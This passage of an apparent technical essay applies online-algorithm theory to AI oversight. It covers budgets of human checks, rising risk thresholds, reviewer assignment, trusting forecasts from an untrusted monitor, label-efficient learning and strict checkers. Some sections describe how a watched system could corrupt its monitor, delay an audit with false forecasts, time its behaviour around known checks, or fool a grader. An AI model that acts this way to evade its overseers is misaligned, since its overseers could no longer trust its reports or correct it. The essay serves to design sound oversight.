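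For risks between 0.001 and 1, the ratio is about 7.9. The bar starts low and roughly doubles with every ten checks:

| Checks already spent, out of 100 | Lowest risk that still gets a check |
|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 1.9% |
| 75 | 14% |
| 90 | 45% |
| 99 | 92% |

The minimum of 0.001 is not much of a restriction. If the overseers ignore every output below it, they catch at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 fewer harmful outputs a week in expectation. Each of the 100 checks is a noticeable share of the total, and the exact worst-case ratio is about 8.2.

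The proof compares the outputs the rule released with those it checked. If the week ends with a fraction Z of the checks spent, every released output had a risk below Ψ(Z), because the bar never falls. A plan that spent all 100 checks on released outputs would therefore gain less than 100 × Ψ(Z). Every output the rule checked had a risk at or above the bar at that moment, so the rule gained at least 100 times the area under the bar from 0 to Z. The exponential shape makes this area exactly Ψ(Z)/(ln(U/L) + 1) wherever the adversary stops beyond the flat opening stretch. If the week ends with half the checks spent, for example, the rule has gained at least 0.24 and the alternative plan less than 1.92. Outputs that both plans check only bring the two totals closer together.

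Checking the first 100 outputs that arrive has a ratio of 1,000, because they may all have a risk of 0.1% and the next 100 may all be harmful. No rule, even a randomised one, can achieve a ratio much below 7.9. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove a lower bound of ln(U/L), which is 6.9 here. Their adversary sends a full batch of 100 outputs at the lowest risk, then a batch at a slightly higher risk, and so on. It may stop after any batch, so a rule has to save checks for batches that may never come. The lower bound grows without limit as U/L grows, so having more checks does not remove the need for known bounds on the risk.

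The paper also describes a simpler alternative, suggested by an anonymous reviewer, in which the overseers pick a bar at random from a list of powers of two and keep it all week. On average this achieves a ratio of the same order, but it may catch nothing in a single week, and it stops working if the adversary finds out which bar the overseers drew. The rising bar is deterministic, and its bound holds every week, even against an adversary who knows the formula.

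The rule wastes checks in ordinary weeks because it saves them for a disaster that doesn't arrive. If no output all week has a risk above 1%, it stops after 42 checks and leaves the other 58 unused. The same thing happened when Chakrabarty and colleagues simulated an advertiser with a $1,000 budget and rival bids drawn at random. The rule stopped winning auctions about a fifth of the way through and left $425 unspent. It still earned about 40% of the best possible profit, compared with a guarantee of about 13%. When they let the advertiser bid more freely once the remaining budget could cover the remaining auctions, profit rose above 70%. That change requires a forecast of future traffic, which overseers with a weekly quota can often make.

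### How many harms a good ratio can miss

The guarantee compares the rule with the best plan that knows the future but has the same 100 checks. Suppose the first 100 outputs of the week each have exactly the risk needed to get a check. The rule spends all its checks on them and catches about 12 harmful outputs in expectation. If 300 outputs that are certain to be harmful then arrive, all of them go out unchecked. The best plan would have checked 100 of those 300, catching 8.2 times as many harmful outputs as the rule did, so the rule has still met its guarantee.

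A better selection rule could have saved at most a third of those 300. In a benchmark that Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built for *Risk Is Not Review Value*, 360 of 720 answers were wrong and reviewers could check only 144, so even a perfect selector would leave 60% of the wrong answers unchecked. Ranking the answers by estimated risk left 60.5% unchecked, a competitive ratio of about 1.01. The ranking was therefore close to optimal, even though it missed most of the wrong answers.

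*Admission Control to Minimize Rejections* (Blum, Kalai and Kleinberg, 2004) raised this problem for networks that accept or reject calls. An algorithm with a good ratio on accepted calls may reject the vast majority of calls when it was possible to reject very few. The paper counts rejections instead, and for some kinds of network it gives algorithms that reject at most twice as many calls as the best plan.

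Overseers would also prefer a bound on missed harms, but such a bound fails if they cannot cancel checks. Suppose they can check 100 outputs, and 100 arrive, each with a 0.1% risk of harm. If a rule releases any of them unchecked and nothing else arrives, the ratio of its expected missed harms to the best plan's is infinite, because the best plan misses nothing. The rule must therefore check all 100. If 100 certainly harmful outputs follow, the rule misses all of them, while the best plan misses 0.1 harms in expectation, a ratio of 1,000. Blum and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the algorithm cancel calls it has already accepted. *Admission Control to Minimize Rejections and Online Set Cover*, which later improved their bounds for general networks, also treats cancellation as essential. Overseers cannot recover time a reviewer has already spent, but if they keep a queue, they can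 swap a waiting output for a riskier one before its review starts.

Blum and colleagues say that a network should be upgraded when even the best plan would reject a large share of the calls. For overseers, the equivalent is adding reviewers or reducing the number of outputs. They can't tell from a competitive ratio when they have reached that point, so they would have to track the estimated number of harmful outputs that go out unchecked, which is the sum of the risk scores of all unchecked outputs.

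A check is useful when it might change the decision, so risk can also be a poor guide to which outputs a human should check. If a company can block outputs automatically, it has little reason to have a human check one that is 99% likely to be harmful. Lykouris and Weng describe platforms that remove posts above one threshold, keep posts below another and send those in between to reviewers. They argue that even this is too crude, because some types of post are much less predictable than their average harmfulness suggests, and fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are.

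Park and colleagues instead multiply risk by severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct the error, then divide by the cost of the review. With the same 144 checks, this ranking selected about 102 errors that could be repaired with the available evidence, compared with about 43 under the ranking by risk. It did so by skipping errors that are hard to fix. In one detailed run, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, and overall the severity-weighted total of unchecked errors rose. Their main measure doesn't count the benefit of blocking a wrong answer that nobody can repair. In safety work, blocking may be the main purpose of a check, so overseers who adopted this score unchanged could direct reviewers away from the outputs that most need blocking.

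The knapsack model also assumes that the values of separate checks add up. This is doubtful for an agent working through a long task, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models such work as a series of stages, only some of which a human can review, and measures the quality of the finished product rather than of each stage.

### Dividing the work among several reviewers

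With several reviewers, the overseers must also decide who checks each output. The closest theoretical problem is online budgeted allocation, in which items arrive one at a time and several parties with fixed budgets bid for each one. The algorithm gives the item to one party and collects that party's bid, or the rest of its budget if that is less. In the oversight illustration, the parties are reviewers, the budgets are their hours, and a bid is the number of hours of useful review that a reviewer could give an output. The aim is to maximize the team's total hours of useful review. Ratios in this literature are the algorithm's total divided by the best possible total, so higher is better and 1 is perfect.

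A constant ratio is possible here without limits like L and U, because an hour of budget always yields an hour of value. The greedy method, which gives each item to whoever would pay the most for it, achieves 1/2, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more in general. If every bid is tiny compared with the budgets, another deterministic algorithm approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. Randomised algorithms also achieve 1 − 1/e when each item uses up a whole budget. Researchers had long conjectured that this ratio was achievable for bids of any size.

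*The Competitive Ratio of Online Budgeted Allocation is Strictly Smaller than 1-1/e* (Panigrahi and Zhang, October 2026) refuted the conjecture. The classical argument for the limit of 1 − 1/e uses a series of rounds in which every remaining party bids for one item, and then a random party drops out. The best plan gives each item to the party that is about to leave, while an algorithm that cannot see ahead uses up the budgets of parties that will be needed later.

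The new construction adds a phase with items that each use half of a party's budget. Every party in a group can take the first such item, but only a randomly chosen half of the group can take the second. The best plan gives both items to the same party, which uses its budget exactly. An online algorithm must assign the first item before it knows who can take the second, and half the time it chooses a party that cannot. A manager has the same difficulty when assigning a two-hour job to one of several reviewers with four hours left each, because the next two-hour job may need expertise that the chosen reviewer lacks.

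The loss lowers the limit by only about one ten-thousandth. The best known algorithm guarantees only 0.504, so most of the uncertainty about the true ratio remains. Panigrahi and Zhang obtained their first construction from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and then simplified it considerably. The older result for tiny bids is more useful to overseers because it suggests breaking reviews into short tasks.

### When the risk scores come from an untrusted monitor

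The rising bar rule assumes that the risk scores are accurate. Unlike a ranking at the end of the week, it also depends on their scale. If a monitor reports a tenth of the true risk, a bar of 1.9% lets through outputs with a true risk of up to 19%. Moderate errors only weaken the guarantee. If every score is within a factor of 2 of the true risk, the scores may understate the value of the best plan by a factor of 2 and overstate the value of the rule's choices by the same factor, so the ratio rises at most fourfold, from 8.2 to about 33. But if the monitor gives a disastrous output a score near zero, the rule releases it, and no bound on the scores limits the harm.

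The theory of algorithms with predictions deals with advice of unknown quality. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2018) studies ski rental with such advice. In the earlier example, a day's review costs 1 unit and the audit costs 10. Suppose an AI monitor now forecasts how many days the system will stay in service.

Overseers who simply follow the monitor's forecast buy the audit immediately if the forecast is 10 days or more, and otherwise never buy it. If the forecast is right, they pay the minimum. If the forecast is 5 days and the system runs for 1,000, they pay 1,000 instead of 10, and the ratio of what they pay to the minimum grows without limit as the system runs longer.

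Kumar and colleagues introduce a number λ between 0 and 1 that expresses distrust. If the audit costs b days of review and the forecast is at least b days, the overseers buy at the start of day λb. If the forecast is shorter, they wait until day b/λ. (Both are rounded up to whole days.) The ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is. With λ = 0.5 and b = 10, the overseers buy on day 5 or day 20, and the bounds are 1.5 and 3. The actual costs are slightly better:

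| Forecast | What happens | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | System runs for 10 days or more | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 days or more | System retired on day 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Under 10 days | System retired on day 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Under 10 days | System runs for 20 days or more | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

Without a forecast, the overseers could guarantee a ratio of 1.9 by buying on day 10. Relying on the monitor lowers the guaranteed ratio to 1.4 when the monitor is right, but raises it to 2.9 when the monitor is badly wrong. Between these extremes, the ratio is at most 1 + λ plus a term that grows with the error. If the system runs for 10 days or more and the forecast is off by two days, this bound is 1.9, no better than ignoring the monitor.

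Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, assume that wrong advice comes from a malicious source. Their rule also buys on day 5 if the advice is that the system will run for at least 10 days, but otherwise it buys on day 10 rather than day 20. Its worst-case ratio is 1.4 when the advice is right and 2.8 when it is wrong, and they prove that no deterministic rule can improve on that pair, however detailed the advice. To achieve 1.4 when the system will run for 15 days, a rule must buy by day 5 on some advice. A malicious adviser can give that same advice and have the system retired on the day of the purchase. If the overseers buy on day 5, they pay 14 when 5 would have been enough, which is a ratio of 2.8. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse.

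Randomising the day of purchase improves the trade-off. When an audit costs far more than a day's review, the randomised algorithm of Kumar and colleagues with λ = 0.5 has ratios of about 1.27 and 2.54. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it achieves a better trade-off than any deterministic rule.

An AI monitor could be wrong because usage has changed since its training, or because the system it watches has found a way to influence it. The bounds hold in both cases because they don't depend on where the advice comes from. They limit cost, but an overseer may care more about when the audit takes place. Under the first rule with λ = 0.5, the monitor can postpone the audit from day 10 to day 20 by falsely forecasting early retirement. Under the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues, it can bring the audit forward but can't delay it beyond day 10, which makes their rule safer if the audit is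 there to find something dangerous.

To choose how far to trust the monitor, the overseers must estimate how often it will mislead them. If they weight the ratios of 1.4 and 2.8 by how often they expect each, following the monitor's advice improves on 1.9 as long as it misleads them less than about 36% of the time. A good track record supports such an estimate only if future errors will resemble past ones. A monitor that behaved like Christiano's predictor, accurate on trivial questions and wrong on important ones, would build up a good track record and then cause harm.

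Calibrated predictions allow a more detailed rule. When a calibrated monitor gives events a probability of 20%, they happen 20% of the time. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) bases its rule on the predicted probability that the system will outlast the break-even point. At 80% or below, the rule is to wait the full 10 days. At 90%, it is to buy after about three and a third days, with an expected ratio of at most 1.6. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, the expected ratio never exceeds 1.8, compared with 2 for the best worst-case rule in the paper's continuous version of the problem.

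This is an average over the kind of cases the developers used to calibrate the monitor, so it may not hold for new data. Shen and colleagues allow for some error by making the rule more cautious. With an allowance of 5 percentage points, the worst-case ratio is about 5.6. With an allowance of a third or more, the rule is to wait the full 10 days regardless of the predictions.

Forecasts can also help in choosing which outputs to check. *Near-Optimal Consistency-Robustness Trade-Offs for Learning-Augmented Online Knapsack Problems* (2024) considers predictions of the critical value, which is roughly the lowest risk at which the best plan would still check an output. If this value is certain to lie between 5% and 10%, the achievable ratio falls from 7.9 to 2 + ln 2, or about 2.7. When the prediction may be wrong, the paper proves a trade-off like the one in ski rental.

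Overseers could also use some checks on outputs drawn at random, regardless of the monitor's scores. If they use 20 of the 100 this way, the threshold rule has 80 left. A harmful output that the monitor scores as safe then has only a 20 in 10,000 (0.2%) chance of reaching a reviewer, which is little protection against a single disaster. If the monitor misses 300 harmful outputs in a week, however, the reviewers have about a 45% chance of finding at least one, which would give them evidence that the monitor is missing something.

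## Learning from a small number of human labels

Checking an output gives overseers a chance to stop it if it is harmful. It also produces a correct answer, or label, which a learner can use to avoid similar mistakes later. If overseers check 100 of the 10,000 requests that arrive each week, they will have 10,000 labels after a million requests, which takes a little under two years.

In *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, Helmbold and Panizza (1997) studied how many mistakes a learner must make when labels are scarce and an adversary picks the requests, a problem they called label-efficient prediction. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) extended the problem to the case where no rule is perfect and proved upper and lower bounds on regret that match up to a constant.

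### Why the timing must be random

The basic method needs an ordinary online learning algorithm, such as halving or Hedge, and a coin. For a horizon of T requests and a budget of k labels:

1. Answer each request as the algorithm directs.
2. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability k/T, which is 1% in the example.
3. On heads, ask a human for the correct answer and update the algorithm. On tails, change nothing.

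The algorithm therefore learns from about 10,000 requests and ignores the other 990,000.

If the learner instead asked about every hundredth request, an adversary who knew the schedule could send easy requests at those moments and hard ones in between, and humans would see none of the learner's mistakes. With the coin, the adversary must choose the request and its correct answer before the flip, so every mistake has a 1% chance of reaching a human, even if the adversary knows all the earlier flips.

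Some random schedules still fail. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that divides time into equal blocks and makes one check at a random moment in each. An adaptive adversary sends an easy input until the check has happened, then switches to an input on which the rules disagree. On average half the block remains, and the learner can only guess, so it is wrong for about a quarter of the whole period no matter how many blocks there are. A system that could tell when this week's audit was over could exploit the audit in the same way. Independent coin flips prevent this, because the chance of another check is still 1% immediately after a check.

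The disadvantage is an uneven workload. The coin produces 100 checks a week on average, but more than 120 in about one week in fifty. If the total budget is strict, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives a formula for lowering the probability of a check. Lowering it from 1% to 0.965% keeps the total within 10,000 checks with a probability above 99%.

### The cost of seeing fewer labels

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that this method works with any online learning algorithm that has a regret bound. Suppose the algorithm's regret is at most R(k) when it sees the correct answer in all of k rounds. If it sees each answer with probability k/T over T rounds, it makes k queries in expectation and its regret is at most

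(T/k) × R(k).

The proof has three steps:

1. The coin is independent of the request, the learner's action and the correct answer. The answered rounds are therefore a fair sample, and the expected regret over all T rounds is T/k times the expected regret over the answered ones.
2. On the answered rounds, the learner behaves exactly as it would in a shorter game with full feedback. The adversary may use the unanswered rounds to plan its next move, but the full-feedback bound already covers every adversary, including one that plans in this way. If the learner receives K answers, its regret on those rounds is at most R(K).
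3. K varies around its mean, k. The theorem requires R to be concave, meaning that each extra round adds no more to the bound than the one before. For such a function the average of R(K) is at most R(k), a fact known as Jensen's inequality.

In the example, T/k is 100. If one of the 1,024 rules is always right, halving makes at most 10 mistakes with full feedback. The learner therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes in expectation, about 100 for each mistake that a human sees. Helmbold and Panizza's bound is 990 because they do not count the 10 mistakes on requests where the learner asked for a label.

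If no rule is perfect, the regret is on the order of T√(ln N / k), where N is the number of rules. This is about 26,000 more mistakes than the best rule makes, though the exact figure depends on the proof. The main theorem in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* has an extra factor of √2, which gives about 37,000. Using the sharper bound for Hedge in the reduction gives about 18,600. The table uses the sharper bound.

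| Expected labels per million requests | Mistakes if one rule is always right | Mistakes beyond the best rule's if none is |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,860 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 5,890 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 18,600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 58,900 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 186,000 |

Cutting the number of labels by a factor of 100 multiplies the worst-case bound by 100 if a perfect rule exists, but only by 10 if none does. In an intermediate case, where the best rule is wrong 1,000 times in a million, a refined bound in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* is of the order of 3,500.

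When no rule is perfect, the bound on regret per request depends on the number of labels, not the number of requests. With 10,000 labels, the bound is 1.9 percentage points whether the system handles a million requests or a billion. Overseers can therefore treat labels like the sample in an opinion poll, whose precision hardly depends on the size of the population. The total number of mistakes still grows in proportion to the number of requests.

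These bounds hold on average over the coin flips. In an unlucky run the humans may see few of the learner's mistakes, and an adaptive adversary can exploit that. In the example, the book's bound that holds with 99% probability is about 268,000, more than a quarter of all requests, though part of the difference comes from loose constants in the proof.

Plaut and colleagues mainly use the version with a perfect rule. Their learner tries to predict what a mentor would do, and they assume that the hypothesis class contains the mentor's policy. That policy is then a perfect rule by definition, even if the mentor's judgement is bad. The reduction is the first step in their proof about irreversible actions, which needs further assumptions about the mentor and the environment.

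### Asking about disagreements instead

A learner that asks at random uses many labels on requests where every surviving rule gives the same answer. If one rule is known to be perfect, the learner gains nothing from those labels. Helmbold and Panizza consider a learner that asks whenever the surviving rules disagree and waits for the answer before acting. Each label removes at least one rule, so the learner needs at most 1,023 labels, and it never acts wrongly. In the example, the comparable figures for random asking are 10,000 labels and 990 mistakes.

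The advantage disappears for larger classes, because an adversary can arrange the requests so that each label removes only one rule. With about a million rules, a learner that asks about every disagreement might need a million labels. A learner that asks at random, using 10,000 labels, would make at most about 2,000 mistakes, since doubling the number of rules adds only 100 to its mistake bound. Asking about every disagreement also fails if the best rule is ever wrong, because the learner then discards that rule.

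A learner can combine the two methods by flipping its coin only when the surviving rules disagree, which saves labels without weakening the bound on mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza do slightly better by asking for labels more often when the rules are evenly split. But no refinement makes up for having very few labels. With 100 labels for a million requests and 1,024 rules, an adversary can force any learner that follows the majority of the surviving rules to make more than 2,200 mistakes in expectation.

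### Acting on the human's answer

In the basic method, the learner acts before it receives the label. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner ask a human first and then take the action the human recommends. One of the paper's examples is an online platform whose reviewers can look at only a few posts.

With enough labels, answering 10% of requests correctly can remove far more than 10% of the regret. Ignoring the number of rules, the best achievable regret is on the order of T/√k for small label budgets and T²/k² for larger ones. The change happens when k is about T^(2/3), or 10,000 in the example. With 1,024 rules, the improvement in Russo and colleagues' upper bound starts at about 15,000 labels. At 100,000 labels, the bound is about 1,400 mistakes more than the best rule makes, compared with about 23,500 from the small-budget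 part of the formula.

This is because regret compares the learner with a single rule. Learning is hard when even the best rule is often wrong, and a human who gives the best answer for each request then does much better than that rule. The learner's gains on the requests the human answers offset its losses on the others. The result requires the human to always be right, and the proof covers only an oblivious adversary. Overseers with 100 checks per 10,000 requests would get no benefit, because the improvement begins only with more checks.

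### Correcting an imperfect expert

A human answer can be useful even when it is wrong. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks daily temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. Anyone who had to use its forecasts unchanged might not pay for them, but they would be valuable to someone who could subtract the bias. Similarly, a reviewer who is consistently too strict about one type of request can still help a learner that corrects for the strictness.

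In their method, the learner has its own free prediction and can buy an answer from one of several experts. Before buying, it fixes a correction as a function of the distance between the expert's answer and the learner's prediction. It then applies the correction to the answer. Deciding which experts are worth paying is difficult while the learner is still learning to correct their answers. A good expert may look bad at first because the correction is poor, and if the learner stops buying that expert's answers, the correction never improves.

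Montreuil and colleagues show that the total error from unfinished corrections grows at most logarithmically with the number of purchases. The learner allows for this error in its estimates and keeps buying from an expert who might still be worth the fee. Its regret over T rounds is on the order of √T log T, measured against a comparator that knows the probabilities involved and picks the best expert and correction in each round.

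In tests on one synthetic and three temperature datasets, the method's combined cost of errors and fees was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers without correcting them. Most of this improvement seems to come from the corrections, because a simpler purchasing rule did equally well on three of the four datasets when the researchers added the same correction method.

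None of the experts in these tests was human. The method also assumes that the learner sees the true outcome in every round, whether or not it requested an answer. That is reasonable when forecasting tomorrow's temperature, but a reviewer's verdict is often the only evidence of whether an AI system acted well, and a learner with no other evidence will copy the reviewer's biases.

### Combining a cheap score with expensive outcomes

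Overseers may have a score for every action, such as an automated grader's, but be able to investigate only a limited number of actions thoroughly. Lee and Kosorok (2026) study this arrangement in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*. After each action, the learner sees a proxy score and then decides whether to observe the true outcome, which it can do at most B times.

The algorithm is more likely to request the outcome when the policies that still look promising disagree about which action to take and the proxy leaves more uncertainty about the outcome. If those policies would all have taken the same action, the outcome cannot help to choose between them. If the proxy already predicts the outcome accurately, observing the outcome adds little.

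Unequal probabilities would normally bias the learner, because the true outcomes it requests are no longer a representative sample. To correct for this, the algorithm starts from the proxy's prediction. Whenever it requests the true outcome, it adds the true outcome minus the prediction, divided by the probability of making the request. Suppose the prediction is 0.8, the true outcome is 0.5 and the probability of a request is 10%. The learner records 0.8 nine times in ten, and 0.8 + (0.5 − 0.8)/0.1 = −2.2 one time in ten. The average is 0.5, which is the true outcome, even though the proxy is wrong. A bad proxy makes the record noisier, and the noise grows as the probability of a request falls.

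When the policies disagree, the algorithm keeps the probability of buying at or above a minimum that it sets before it receives the proxy score. This is especially useful when a system might learn to fool the grader, because a reassuring score cannot rule out an investigation.

Lee and Kosorok prove that the regret is at most of the order of √(KT log N) × (1 + √(T/B)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of available actions, N the number of policies, T the number of rounds, and B the number of outcomes the learner can observe. With 10,000 outcomes observed over a million rounds, the factor in brackets is 11.

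They also show that a learner can do much better if it sees the proxy before deciding whether to buy an outcome. In their example there are two actions. The outcome reveals which is better only in rare rounds, and the proxy identifies those rounds. Suppose they occur once in 200 rounds and the wrong action adds 1/200 to the regret per round. A learner that sees the proxy first waits for such a round and buys one outcome, so its expected regret is at most about 1. A learner that must decide before seeing the proxy, with 100 purchases for a million rounds, can have a regret of at least 1,250.

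These results assume that the average outcome of an action in a given context stays the same over time, so they no longer cover every possible sequence. This assumption lets the learner apply what it learned last year to this year's requests.

### What the assumption of random data buys

Assuming random data does not improve the worst-case rate, because the lower bound in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* already uses random data. Suppose one rule always approves, another always refuses, and the correct answers are independent coin flips that favor one side 50.25% of the time. After 10,000 labels, a learner has at least a 28% chance of choosing the worse rule, which makes mistakes 0.5 percentage points more often than the better one, so the expected regret over a million requests is at least 1,400.

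Random data help a lot when one rule is clearly better than the rest. Suppose the best of the 1,024 rules has an error rate at least 5 percentage points below every other rule's. The overseers could label the first 10,000 requests, run Hedge on them, and then use the rule with the fewest errors for the remaining 990,000. By standard probability bounds, the expected regret is then less than 400, compared with 18,600 under the adversarial guarantee. But an adversary could make one rule right on the first 10,000 requests and wrong on all the others, and make a second rule do the opposite. The same plan would then have a regret of about 980,000.

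When data are random, overseers can also move labels to the tasks that need them most. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that uses AI predictions for many tasks and wants to estimate an average for each one, such as the average answer to a survey question. Human labels correct the predictions. The difficulty of a task is the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If the difficulties are known, the best number of labels for a task is proportional to

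√(importance × difficulty / cost per label).

This is a version of a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. In the survey that Ye and colleagues analysed, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. For two equally important tasks at those extremes, the rule would give 759 of 1,000 labels to the harder one. The total squared error would be about 21% lower than with 500 labels each.

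In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so the proposed algorithm estimates them from the labels as they arrive and favours tasks that might still be difficult. Having to learn the difficulties adds an error of order (ln B)/B² for a budget of B labels, which soon becomes negligible because the estimation error shrinks only like 1/B. To reach the same accuracy as an equal split, the algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer labels on synthetic data, but only up to 4.5% fewer on the real survey of 68 questions.

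Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation also assumes that posts arrive at random, so what reviewers find in some posts is evidence about later posts of the same type. This evidence becomes unreliable if a type of post or request changes after the overseers have classified it as easy. Neyman's rule gives such a type few labels, so the overseers may be slow to notice the change. Random sampling of 1% of all requests continues to cover every type in proportion to its traffic, including types that have never caused trouble.

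## Learning a checker that must never pass a wrong answer

Helmbold and Panizza's learner that asks about every disagreement among its rules never acts wrongly if one of them is perfect, but with 1,024 rules it may need 1,023 human answers. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) developed a general theory of such learners, usually called KWIK learning. Overseers who would rather refuse good work than approve bad work can use it to help estimate how many human answers that preference may require.

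### Answering only when certain

In the KWIK framework, an adversary picks the correct rule from the hypothesis class and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know", and it is guaranteed to see the correct answer only if it says "I don't know". A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a limit set beforehand. Performance is measured by how many times the learner says "I don't know".

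Li and colleagues were thinking of agents that explore. In their example, an agent travels repeatedly through a small network and wants the lowest-cost route. It tries the middle route first, which costs 13. A standard regression then predicts that the other routes cost 14, so the agent never tries them and never discovers that the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from those it has already seen. It finds that the cost of one stretch of the top route is still unknown, tries that stretch, and switches to the top route. This agent responds to "I don't know" by exploring, whereas an overseer would hold the action until a human has looked at it.

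The simplest general method, the enumeration algorithm, works like Helmbold and Panizza's learner. It answers when all the surviving rules agree and otherwise says "I don't know", which removes at least one rule each time. For a class H of rules, it therefore says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, while halving makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. With 1,024 rules, these limits are 1,023 and ten. Doubling the class to 2,048 rules raises the limit for enumeration by 1,024 and the limit for halving by one.

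Enumeration can still be far better than memorising answers. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. Thirty patrons can form more than a billion groups, but there are only 870 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner can learn to predict fights without ever being wrong, while saying "I don't know" fewer than 870 times.

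### Noticing what the training data left open

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, saw KWIK learning as a possible starting point for systems that detect when their training data does not settle a question. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification and illustrates it with an old parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

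A KWIK learner with one hypothesis based on the tanks and another based on brightness would output "I don't know" when it first saw an American tank in sunshine, and a human would supply the answer. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after some initial period. KWIK learning offers such guarantees under certain conditions, and it does not require new data to resemble the training data. That would matter if, for example, the Soviets began to disguise their tanks after hearing about the classifier.

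According to the agenda, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules or linear rules with few variables, and nobody knew what guarantees were possible for classes as complex as neural networks. KWIK learning also requires the class to contain a correct hypothesis. If the tank learner has hypotheses about brightness and background but none about tanks, they may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will then give it. One variant of KWIK learning can handle some cases where the class lacks a correct hypothesis, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules.

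MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk by Jessica Taylor, describes a weaker condition. The system starts by assigning a probability to each possible way of labelling the inputs, and each must be at least 1/k of the true probability, for some fixed k. The true probability of any event is therefore at most k times the system's estimate. With k = 100, an event to which the system assigns a probability of one in a million has a true probability of at most one in 10,000. Taylor had only initial results for this approach.

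The agenda also included "conservative concepts". A system learning what a sandwich is might reject some good sandwiches so that it never accepts a toxic one. Unlike a KWIK learner, it has a safe default answer, which is to reject.

### Soundness and completeness errors

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this asymmetry for checkers of step-by-step reasoning, such as a language model's solution to a mathematical problem or its plan for a trip. The checker reads the steps in order and either names a step as the first wrong one or passes the whole chain. It makes a soundness error if it passes a wrong step, and a completeness error if it rejects a correct one. For example, if the first wrong step is step 6, a checker that names step 8 or passes the whole chain makes a soundness error, while one that names step 3 makes a completeness error.

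After each chain, an expert reveals the first wrong step. The problem is realizable, meaning at least one checker in the class H always agrees with the expert. The chains can come from any source in any order. This matters because a language model changes its reasoning in response to the checker's objections, and a checker trained on the old chains may be unreliable on the new ones.

If both kinds of error count equally, the checker can follow the majority of the surviving verifiers at each step, as in halving, and make at most log₂|H| errors. A checker that must never make a soundness error can pass a step only if all surviving verifiers pass it. It makes at most |H| − 1 errors, the same bound as for enumeration.

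Some classes force that many errors. Suppose exactly one of four plans, A to D, is unsafe. The class has four verifiers, each rejecting a different plan.

- The adversary presents plan A. The verifier that rejects A may be the correct one, so the strict checker has to reject the plan. The expert then declares A safe, which eliminates that verifier.
- The same happens with B, and then with C.
- Only the verifier that rejects D is left. From now on the checker passes A, B and C and rejects D.

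The strict checker has made three errors, all of them rejections of safe plans. Halving makes at most one error on such a class, but that error may be passing the unsafe plan. With 1,024 plans, the strict checker can make 1,023 errors. If the plans arrived in random order instead of an order chosen by the adversary, it would still reject about 512 safe plans on average, or about half as many.

A strict checker makes far fewer errors on some other classes of the same size. Balcan and colleagues describe a puzzle in which a farmer ferries items across a river, and the checker must learn which moves the rules allow. If there are ten possible moves and any combination of them may be allowed, there are 1,024 verifiers. The strict checker keeps a list of moves shown to be allowed, which starts empty, and rejects any move not on it. Each error adds a move to the list, so the checker makes at most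 ten errors and never passes a forbidden move.

Strictness does not worsen the worst-case bound here because the class is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two verifiers in the class, it also contains the one that passes only what both pass. The cautious rule that the checker follows is therefore always one of the candidates. In the class of 1,024 plans, the cautious rule is not a candidate at first, because it begins by rejecting every plan, while each candidate rejects only one.

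A learner that rejects whenever it is unsure can also make far fewer mistakes than a KWIK learner gives "I don't know" answers. Suppose a form has 40 yes/no boxes, and a request is acceptable only if certain boxes have certain values. The results of Li and colleagues imply that the rejecting learner makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them rejections of good requests. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. Most of those answers are about bad requests, which the rejecting learner correctly rejects without knowing that they are bad.

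### Allowing a few soundness errors

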